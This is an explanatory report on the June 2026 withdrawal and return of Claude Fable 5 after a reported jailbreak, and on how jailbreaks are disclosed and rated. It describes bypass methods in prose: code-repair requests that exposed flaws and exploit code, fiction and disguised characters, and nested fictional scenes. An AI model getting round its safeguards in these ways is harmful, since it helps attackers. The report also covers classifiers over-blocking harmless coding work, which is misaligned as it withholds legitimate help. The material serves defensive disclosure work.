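Exercises could provide better evidence fairly cheaply. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarterly discussion exercises, as well as practical drills in which teams analyse logs, test containment and time their responses. Researchers could give similar teams the same simulated leak, provide half of them with a guide, and compare how long each team took to block the route the data was leaving by and how many contaminated entries it missed. Until then, a company could run its own drill by planting a harmless instruction in a test email, waiting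 six weeks, and asking its responders to work out from the logs what the assistant did with it.

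## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government in effect made the decision to switch the model off. Incident response guides mostly assume that the company makes this decision itself. The model stayed offline for more than 18 days, and Anthropic brought it back with a new classifier and a set of promises to the government.

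### The launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5. The two share one model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was released only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for companies that defend important software. Fable 5 was released to everyone, with classifiers that pass risky requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

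Anyone who got past all of those classifiers would have Mythos 5's hacking abilities. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports that outsiders made about 100,000 attempts in a public bounty programme and found two jailbreaks for simple tasks, neither universal. It also reports that in Anthropic's automated tests, attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8.

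The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got further. Within a few hours it had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two days it could get the model to take several malicious steps in a row, but never to complete a long attack. AISI warned that these were interim results from a short test and did not measure how strong the safeguards were.

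In its launch post, Anthropic mentioned AISI's progress and said that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible. It hoped to make them so slow and expensive to develop that it could catch them before anyone used them widely.

### Amazon's report

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week and found a way round its safeguards. Kahn (2026) explains in *‘Fix this code’* that the model refused to review flawed code for security problems but would repair the same code, which required it to find the flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

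*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

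Amazon has said little about its role. A spokesperson said that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it does not discuss those conversations. It remains unclear why Amazon tested the safeguards and exactly when it contacted Anthropic. Both companies had agreed through the Frontier Model Forum to share such findings privately, but it is unclear whether Amazon used that channel.

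### The order of 12 June

Accounts of what happened on Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. The letter required a government licence before any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

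The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including many of Anthropic's own employees, because export law treats giving a foreigner controlled technology as an export to their home country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models off for everyone. Opus 4.8 and the company's other models stayed online.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. It advised customers to look for internal tools that called either model automatically, because a company could depend on Fable 5 without any employee choosing it. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in Britain had lost access overnight, according to SiliconANGLE's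 *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

The legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to all foreigners. The essay also questions whether using a hosted model counts as an export, because the user receives only answers, not the model. Commerce could reply that access also makes distillation possible, but under the department's earlier guidance, merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

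### How serious was the bypass?

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that the government had overreacted to a minor finding. The company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, that the flaws involved were simple and already known, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. It warned that recalling models over findings like this would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to everyone.

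Anthropic later tested the claim that weaker models could do the same. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and reached a similar view. She said defenders need a model that can repair code and explain the repair, and that any attempt to block this "would only weaken the model for defense". About 100 security professionals signed an open letter that opposed the controls and named other models that could do similar work.

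David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to either fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks said the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the order once Anthropic fixed the problem. He argued that a bypass could not be minor if it let people operate a cyberweapon, and noted that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as one, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

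Sacks's account is second-hand, based on conversations with people inside and outside government. But Anthropic did not address the alleged refusal in its 12 June statement or its 30 June post. Both accounts may be partly true. A company with 90 minutes and no written evidence might well refuse to withdraw its best model, and an official might reasonably call that a refusal to fix the problem.

Anthropic has the better evidence about what Amazon's researchers obtained. If Haiku 4.5 can write the same exploit, an attacker gains nothing by getting it from Fable 5. However, Anthropic was too generous in describing the technique as allowing only "routine defensive cybersecurity work". Under the categories it published in July, writing exploits is high-risk work that Fable 5's classifiers should block. They failed to block it here, even if the result was harmless.

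The evidence also gives little indication of what the technique could have produced from more difficult code. The officials' fear is most reasonable on this point, because Fable 5 has abilities that Haiku 4.5 lacks, and a request that uncovers a simple flaw in one program might uncover a serious one in another. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it has not published a test of the technique on flaws that only a Mythos-class model could find.

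AISI's jailbreak seems more worrying than Amazon's because it got the model to take malicious steps rather than just repair code. It also seems hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that every potential jailbreak disclosed to the company was benign or minor. But officials have not named AISI's work as a reason for the order.

#### What the Commerce Department explained

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said such work belonged to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not have to.

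CAISI's role is hard to reconcile with this. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI already thought so on 12 June, it is unclear why its assessment would have led to the order. CAISI may have tested the old safeguards only after the order, or officials may have relied on a separate assessment of the model's abilities. CAISI could clear this up by publishing its results, but the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* says that officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations.

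There may have been other reasons for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company's access when the government asked.

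Semafor separately reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic said the White House never raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon for labeling it a supply chain risk. Sacks said that dispute had nothing to do with the order.

### From the order to the return

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials the next day. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. The press reported that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods.

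Lutnick made the first concession on 26 June, when he allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he considered the safeguards appropriate after an evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the technology would reach the wrong people. He did not explain how Anthropic had addressed the original concern.

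Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In his letter, he based the decision on Anthropic's promises to cooperate, according to Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke those promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic still said openly that it expected people to find more jailbreaks, so the government had evidently stopped insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass.

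### The emergency classifier

During the talks, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, the user is notified and the request goes to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

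This is a good result for a repair aimed at one technique. But Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts behind the figure or say how much testers varied the wording. The wording matters because such repairs tend to work less well on altered attacks, as in the *Rapid Response* experiment. Even at a block rate of exactly 99%, someone whose attempts each had an independent 1% chance of success would have even odds of getting through within about 70 tries.

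The figure does not cover unrelated techniques, such as the ones AISI used. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, reports a broader test of Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1, using four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests. All three models resisted most of the attacks, but some succeeded.

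The fallback to Opus 4.8 also makes the repair less effective. Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws and write the same exploit, so a blocked user might get much the same help from the weaker model on the examples in Amazon's report. The repair helps mainly against someone who uses the technique on code whose flaws only Fable 5 can find.

Anthropic hasn't said when the classifier was ready, so it is hard to judge whether the company made the repair within its usual 1 to 10 days. The repair took at most 18 days, the time between the order being issued and lifted, which also included a wait for officials to review the work.

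#### The cost to other users

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. The company had already made its safety margin unusually wide.

The extra blocks affected the work that Moussouris had wanted to protect. Anthropic's July list of uses counts fixing simple or already identified flaws as benign, but a classifier that blocks nearly every use of Amazon's technique will also block some programmers who only want their code fixed.

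Anthropic relaxed these restrictions two months later in Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. According to tbreak, the model is allowed to find flaws in source code, but its safeguards still block writing exploits, penetration testing and searching compiled programs for flaws. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The founder of one company that routes requests between models told Axios that his customers had wanted to depend less on Claude partly because of these interruptions.

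Anthropic first imposed an emergency block on an indirect way of finding flaws, then later allowed users to ask for flaws directly. This doesn't mean the emergency classifier was a mistake, since other models had improved in the meantime and a temporary block is a normal way to gain time. But the change suggests that the behaviour in Amazon's report was never among the most dangerous things Fable 5 could do. Anthropic hasn't published enough to show whether users of Fable 5.1 now face fewer interruptions than they did before the June order.

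### Anthropic's commitments

In its post of 30 June, Anthropic made four commitments to the government and separately promised round-the-clock monitoring of the main channels for reporting jailbreaks. The table shows what had followed by the autumn.

| Commitment | What Anthropic promised | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Early access | Officials can test important new models and their safeguards before release, with help from Anthropic's staff | CAISI tested the repaired safeguards before Fable 5 returned |
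| Rapid notice | Officials hear quickly about significant jailbreaks and misuse, and see threat reports before publication | Anthropic says it shared findings from its September threat report with authorities where appropriate |
| Joint research | Dedicated teams and a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing | Anthropic gave no amount or start date in its post |
| Common standard | Shared, voluntary rules for testing and security across the industry | Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks in July |
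| Round-the-clock monitoring | A new team to watch for urgent jailbreak reports | Anthropic opened a reporting programme on HackerOne, but did not mention the team in its July update |

Early access was partly an existing practice, since Anthropic had given CAISI and AISI several versions of its classifiers to test before releasing Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in 2025. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had also told government officials about the Fable 5 launch several times in advance and that they had not objected. More early testing might have uncovered Amazon's technique, but earlier access alone did not prevent the June crisis.

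Rapid notice would probably have helped more. If Anthropic had taken Amazon's finding to officials itself, with a comparison against weaker models, they would not have first heard about it from Jassy. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic now gives such notice, because it would normally be confidential. Anthropic also promised to take part in the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle, but Gold Eagle handles software flaws, not jailbreaks.

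The wording leaves Anthropic a lot of discretion. Anthropic promised to notify "appropriate" officials "quickly" about "significant" jailbreaks, without setting a deadline or defining those terms. It also promised to begin temporary repairs immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, giving the example of a jailbreak that attackers were already using to devastate power grids or banks. Amazon's finding would have been far below that threshold.

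The government's conditions are even vaguer. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* lists them as addressing security risks, helping to develop standards and reporting malicious activity. Lutnick can reimpose the controls if he decides that Anthropic has not met the conditions, so the company has a strong incentive to cooperate but can't know exactly what would count as a failure.

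### What a less drastic response could have been

Instead of withdrawing Fable 5, Anthropic could have sent requests to review or repair code to Opus 4.8 while it trained the new classifier. Fable 5 already sent most biology and chemistry questions there. The change would have annoyed programmers, who are among Fable 5's main users, but everyone else could have kept using it.

Ninety minutes was probably too short for a proper repair, since Anthropic needs at least that long just to build and evaluate a classifier. A crude temporary block might have been possible, but only if the company had prepared one in advance and knew what the officials wanted blocked.

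A pause of two or three days that Anthropic chose and explained would also have harmed the company much less than 18 days under an order it didn't control. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. That claim was made in hindsight, and it may not be true if the security agencies already wanted controls.

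The government also had narrower options. Amazon had bypassed safeguards that Anthropic lifts for Mythos 5's vetted users, so the bypass was no reason to take Mythos 5 away from them. If officials were worried about who had access, they could have cut off only the organisations they had not already approved. Lutnick did something close to this on 26 June. Doing it on 12 June would have spared hospitals and software companies two weeks without a tool for finding flaws in their own systems.

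For Fable 5, officials could have given Anthropic the evidence in writing, asked CAISI to compare the results with those from weaker models, and set a deadline of a few days. Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that some export restrictions on AI models may be justified, told CyberScoop that such decisions need "a transparent, risk-based process". Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe models under a fair legal process. Neither position would rule out an emergency withdrawal.

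The best argument for acting at once is that a withdrawal can be reversed, unlike many successful cyberattacks. Officials who don't know how far a bypass goes may prefer to stop everything and investigate. The argument is weaker here because the order did not remove the demonstrated ability from the market. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the other models that could do the same work stayed available. An administration official told Axios that those models did not reach the level of risk that Mythos had set. The case for the withdrawal therefore depended on what the technique might have done with Fable 5's greater abilities, and CAISI could have begun testing that on the first day.

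Officials also seem to have treated a later case differently. Forkast notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went on general release even though AISI's findings suggested that its jailbreaks might be more severe than Fable 5's. OpenAI had also faced government reviews, which it called unsustainable. But companies can't easily prepare for an emergency if they don't know which findings will trigger one.

The episode may also discourage companies from reporting bypasses they find in other companies' models, or make them more careful about whom they tell. Defenders depend on such reports. Amazon told a partner about a flaw, and within days the partner had lost its best model and Amazon's own engineers had lost access to it. One of those engineers told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that Amazon had "snitched".

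## Reporting and rating jailbreaks

Amazon could take its finding about Fable 5 straight to Anthropic because it was one of Anthropic's largest investors. An independent researcher who discovers a jailbreak must first find out who will accept a report of it, which depends on which company made the model and what the jailbreak gets the model to do.

Software companies have long used bounty programmes to pay outsiders who report flaws, but they were slow to pay for jailbreaks. In August 2024, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers.

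### Where to send a jailbreak

If a freelance researcher found one jailbreak that got Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini to answer dangerous questions about both biology and hacking, she would have to file several reports under different terms.

She could apply to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* to test Claude's biology answers. If Anthropic accepts her, she signs a non-disclosure agreement and receives a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a copy of the latest model and its classifiers. A new universal jailbreak can earn her up to $35,000. The maximum reward was $15,000 in 2024 and $25,000 the following year, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

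Anthropic opened a separate channel in July 2026 for reporting jailbreaks that produce hacking answers, after the government had forced Fable 5 offline. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe it as much more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing an agreement. They can also tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers.

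| Programme | What it accepts | Who can report | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information on biological threats | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a repair |
| Anthropic, cyber | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| OpenAI, weapons | Jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Accepted applicants | Bounty | Only with OpenAI's consent |
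| Google | Feedback through its products; its security programme excludes jailbreaks | Any user | None | No agreed process |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why Anthropic treats hacking more openly than biology. The timing supports them, but the difference also has a practical basis, since defenders can patch a software flaw that a jailbreak reveals but have no comparable fix for instructions for a biological weapon.

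The cyber channel doesn't pay, which is odd. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, Anthropic itself has warned that researchers may sell jailbreaks on the black market if they have no legitimate, well-paid way to report them.

They also say that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to report a weapons jailbreak, which is overstated for Anthropic. In January 2026, its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page had a public form for universal jailbreaks on biological threats. Its general bug bounty policy, from May 2026, excludes jailbreaks but gives an email address for them, though getting a useful reply is harder than finding somewhere to send a report.

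Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's alternative, clicking "thumbs down" on an answer and choosing a label such as "Offensive/Unsafe". They received no acknowledgement and found nowhere to describe how the jailbreak worked. Google has argued that a disclosure programme is the wrong solution because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. A complete fix may require such work, but the *Rapid Response* experiment showed that a few examples can be enough to block most of a jailbreak family.

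Barton-Cooper had a worse experience with SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. In October 2025, he emailed the company's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear guidance on making a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated response. This is only his side, but he did use the address the company gives for such reports.

### Secrecy and legal protection

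If our researcher joins Anthropic's biology programme, she can't publish her jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether she could warn OpenAI about a jailbreak she had already submitted to Anthropic. Yet in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which applies to flaws in its websites and computer systems, Anthropic asks researchers to report a shared flaw to every affected company.

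In software security, by contrast, researchers customarily keep a flaw secret for a few months while the maker repairs it, and they can tell other affected companies privately in the meantime. They then publish the flaw. Knowing that publication is coming gives the maker a reason to hurry.

There is a reasonable case for keeping jailbreaks secret for longer than software flaws. A published flaw no longer threatens anyone who has installed the patch, but a repaired jailbreak may work again after a few changes, or on another company's model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept part of this argument. They would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. They would also let researchers inform governments and other affected developers. This seems better than the present terms, under which the public may never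 learn that a jailbreak existed or how long it worked.

Secrecy can also reduce the number of reports a company receives. After OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, one user of the forum Hacker News wrote that the work was well within their interests but that the agreement was "a lot to ask". Some skilled people clearly stay away, though a few comments can't show how many.

Legal protection is uncertain too. In its general bug bounty policy, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who look for and report vulnerabilities in good faith, though it alone decides who has acted in good faith. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from the programme but invites people to report them by email, so it is unclear whether the promise covers jailbreak research. Barton-Cooper and Gleave see the same problem across the industry, since looking for harmful answers breaks the companies'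 usage rules.

The promise also covers only lawsuits, not the loss of an account. Testing a jailbreak looks much like misusing one to a monitoring system, so our researcher could lose her account before she finishes her report. Researchers in the biology programme are less likely to lose theirs because Anthropic authorises their testing on the copy it supplies.

Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards* describes a separate scheme in which independent researchers and bounty hunters can apply for looser cyber safeguards on some Claude models to help them search for flaws in other software. They must still follow Anthropic's usage policy, so the scheme does not give them general permission to jailbreak Claude.

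### Checking whether it works

Before fixing a jailbreak, a company has to confirm that it works and that the answers it produces are dangerous. For its biology bounty, Anthropic grades how detailed and accurate the answers are, using an internal rubric and its own discretion. Anyone who reports a jailbreak by email instead has to include enough detail for Anthropic to reproduce it. A good report includes the prompt and the number of attempts and successes.

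Public claims are harder to check. In June 2026 the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards with methods that included disguised characters and fictional stories. According to Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of the answers and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The company also reviewed recent use and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content.

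The first of these points may have an innocent explanation, since a tester could mistake an answer from Opus 4.8, Fable 5's fallback for risky requests, for one from Fable 5 itself. Anthropic's review of its own traffic is more useful evidence, although it could miss attacks that the company's detectors don't recognise.

In July, Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak but withheld it. If the jailbreak is real, withholding it protects the public from copycats, but it also prevents outsiders from confirming the claim. Anthropic's reply to the June examples doesn't establish whether the claim is true. A trusted third party could test such a jailbreak privately and announce only whether it worked, which would be more informative than a public post or silence.

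### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Once a company has confirmed a jailbreak, it has to decide how urgently to respond. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for this purpose, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). It covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking.

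An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools can do the same | Produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or tasks |
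| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt that works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or almost as easy to find |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization involve different skills. A jailbreak might produce work that impresses an expert hacker, but only after someone very experienced with language models has spent days on it. That jailbreak would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Inaccurate answers lower the capability gain. If a model lists 50 supposed flaws and only two are real, the attacker still needs the expertise to pick them out.

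The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines the level. But if capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and assigns level 0, even if the jailbreak is universal, easy to use and widely available online.

Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant five, a level 4 jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a level 1 jailbreak. A company that treated the levels as evenly spaced could therefore spend far too much time on minor reports.

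Because of the discoverability axis, a jailbreak can also become more severe without any change in the model. If our researcher found her jailbreak after months of specialist work and told only Anthropic, it would score zero on this axis, but it would get the full score if she then posted it on a popular forum. The higher score is sensible because many more people could use the jailbreak, but it gives a company another reason to prefer secrecy.

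#### Why the level can only go up

An assessor can raise the calculated level if the formula seems to understate the danger, but can't lower it. Anthropic gives several possible reasons for raising it: one answer may be dangerous enough by itself, a fix may be a long way off, or the jailbreak may be much worse when combined with another unfixed jailbreak.

Adding up scores can understate the severity of such cases. A jailbreak that reveals a single devastating flaw in widely used software would score zero for breadth, which would lower its total. The assessor can correct this by raising the level but may not lower it. This prevents a company from calculating a level 4 and then arguing it down to a 2 because the higher number would alarm customers.

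This protection is weaker than it looks because the company also chooses the four scores. Someone who wants a lower level can give the jailbreak a lower score on each axis before adding the scores up. Capability gain matters most, since a zero on that axis determines the result regardless of the other scores.

#### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of programs used to record their activity. Anthropic uses the flaw to show how the same model behaviour can receive different levels at different times.

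- **December 2021.** A hypothetical jailbroken model finds Log4Shell when no other tool can. An attacker gains a way into many systems that have no defence against it, so capability gain is high and the jailbreak is serious.
- **Today.** A jailbroken model finds the same flaw, but it is famous and every scanner detects it. The attacker gains nothing from the model, so capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is level 0.

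At the bookshop, getting the assistant to reveal the end of an unpublished novel would matter until the reviews gave it away.

Anthropic's approach makes sense for measuring how much a jailbreak helps an attacker. SecurityBrief UK says a technique can also count as severe if it greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources an attacker needs. So the level would not automatically drop to 0 for a flaw that a scanner can find only after a month of work by specialists.

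The scale also supports the argument Anthropic made during the dispute over Fable 5. The exploit demonstration in Amazon's report would probably be level 0, because weaker models could write it. But a good assessment has to cover the technique as well as the example. A responsible researcher may choose an old, harmless flaw to demonstrate a jailbreak that could also uncover unknown flaws, and an assessor who rated only the demonstration would put that jailbreak at level 0. The assessor should therefore test the technique on the hardest problems the model can solve.

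A jailbreak that works on several companies' models can be underrated if each company counts the others' jailbroken models as existing tools. Suppose the jailbreak gets both Claude and ChatGPT to find a flaw that no ordinary tool can find. Anthropic could report zero capability gain because the jailbroken ChatGPT also finds the flaw, and OpenAI could do the same because the jailbroken Claude finds it. Assessors should compare what a jailbroken model can do with what attackers can already do without the same jailbreak.

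### How the scale compares with CVSS

Anthropic's scale borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, the association of incident response teams that maintains CVSS, released version 4.0 in November 2023 as the successor to 3.1, the version most people know.

The main difference between the two scales is that CVSS rates the flaw itself, while Anthropic's scale rates what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities. Log4Shell received the maximum CVSS score of 10 in 2021 and still has it, because an unpatched computer is in as much danger as before. A jailbreak's CJS level changes as other tools improve, so it should carry a date, and Anthropic should reassess old jailbreaks from time to time.

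CVSS gave companies, security teams and regulators a common language, but it has been a poor guide to what they should fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research in which choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. A high score doesn't mean that anyone is attacking the flaw or a particular company is exposed to it. CISA has replaced repair deadlines based on CVSS with a decision method that considers more of the circumstances. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days.

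Version 4.0 of CVSS lets users adjust a score for known attacks and for their own systems. In Resilient Cyber's experience, most organisations don't do this, and it expects the same with jailbreaks. The same jailbreak would be a nuisance in a customer service chatbot and an emergency in an agent that can change a company's live systems. None of the four CJS axes measures what the model can access, so a business that uses the model would have to consider this for itself.

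OWASP, the non-profit behind one of the incident response guides, is developing a separate AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which had reached version 0.8 by mid-2026. It covers more than jailbreaks, including contaminated training data and badly behaved agents. Resilient Cyber would like the scoring efforts to be combined, preferably at OWASP. Its author is a founding member of the OWASP project, but the worry about competing scales is fair, because a "high" rating from one company would mean little to another that used a different scale.

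### Who should do the scoring

A developer has the best information about a jailbreak of its own model. Within hours, it can run the attack with each safeguard on and off and search its logs for other people who used it. An outsider may have only a prompt and a few of the model's answers.

The developer also has an incentive to choose a low score. Companies like to announce that their models have withstood outside testing, and a serious jailbreak makes that harder to claim. After June 2026, they also have to worry that a high score might lead the government to withdraw the model. Gleave says that when FAR.AI reports its findings, developers listen but dispute the severity, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't promise to act.

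Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may make this worse. If a company records that a jailbreak is critical and someone later uses it to cause harm, the victims' lawyers could use the record as evidence of negligence. This gives companies a motive to ignore reports, but it doesn't show that SpaceXAI or anyone else ignored one for that reason. An overworked safety team might also leave reports unanswered, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference.

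Companies don't always understate the severity of their own flaws. Microsoft gave EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot, a higher CVSS score than NIST did. But Microsoft had already fixed EchoLeak when it became public, which makes a high score less embarrassing. Researchers also have an incentive to exaggerate, since a more serious jailbreak brings a larger bounty and more attention.

It would be sensible for the developer to assign the first score quickly and for an independent expert to review it if the researcher disagrees. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an appeal of this kind, with a public rubric and published totals. Senior managers would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert. The totals would be especially useful because a company can easily defend one low score but would find it harder to justify overruling its experts in 30 cases out of 40.

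In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive jailbreaks, grade them, warn every affected developer at once and agree a date for publication. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. FAR.AI tests models for a living, so it might benefit from a larger role for outside experts, but the proposal would also help researchers who have no contacts at the companies.

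A clearinghouse still depends on companies to answer it, and an early attempt went badly. In March and April 2025, CERT/CC told seven AI companies about two jailbreaks that worked on many of their models. By the end of April, according to CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), only DeepSeek had sent a statement. CERT/CC also reports there that various companies had made statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, which seems inconsistent with its list of replies.

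### What "resolved" means

One of those two jailbreaks, Inception, is now the subject of a dispute. It has the model imagine one fictional scene inside another. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report from 5 December, relays a researcher's claim that Anthropic had marked it as resolved. He says that he tried the same prompts again a few days before Anthropic's shares went on sale in November, that they still worked on Claude, and that Anthropic didn't answer his reports.

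The researcher is evidently David Kuszmar, whom CERT/CC credits with reporting Inception. Kuszmar (2026), in *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, had described jailbreaks that worked on nearly all the major models and called on companies to slow deployment. CERT/CC's records support the older part of his story. They show that CERT/CC notified Anthropic on 6 March 2025 and had no statement from the company when it published the jailbreak seven weeks later. The evidence for the November test is Kuszmar's own account.

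If he is right, Inception still worked about 20 months after Anthropic first heard of it. How much this matters depends on what Claude revealed, since CERT/CC considered both jailbreaks low in severity on their own. But it would mean that Anthropic either failed to block the exact prompt, which is the easiest fix, or blocked it and later lost the block, perhaps when it released a new model.

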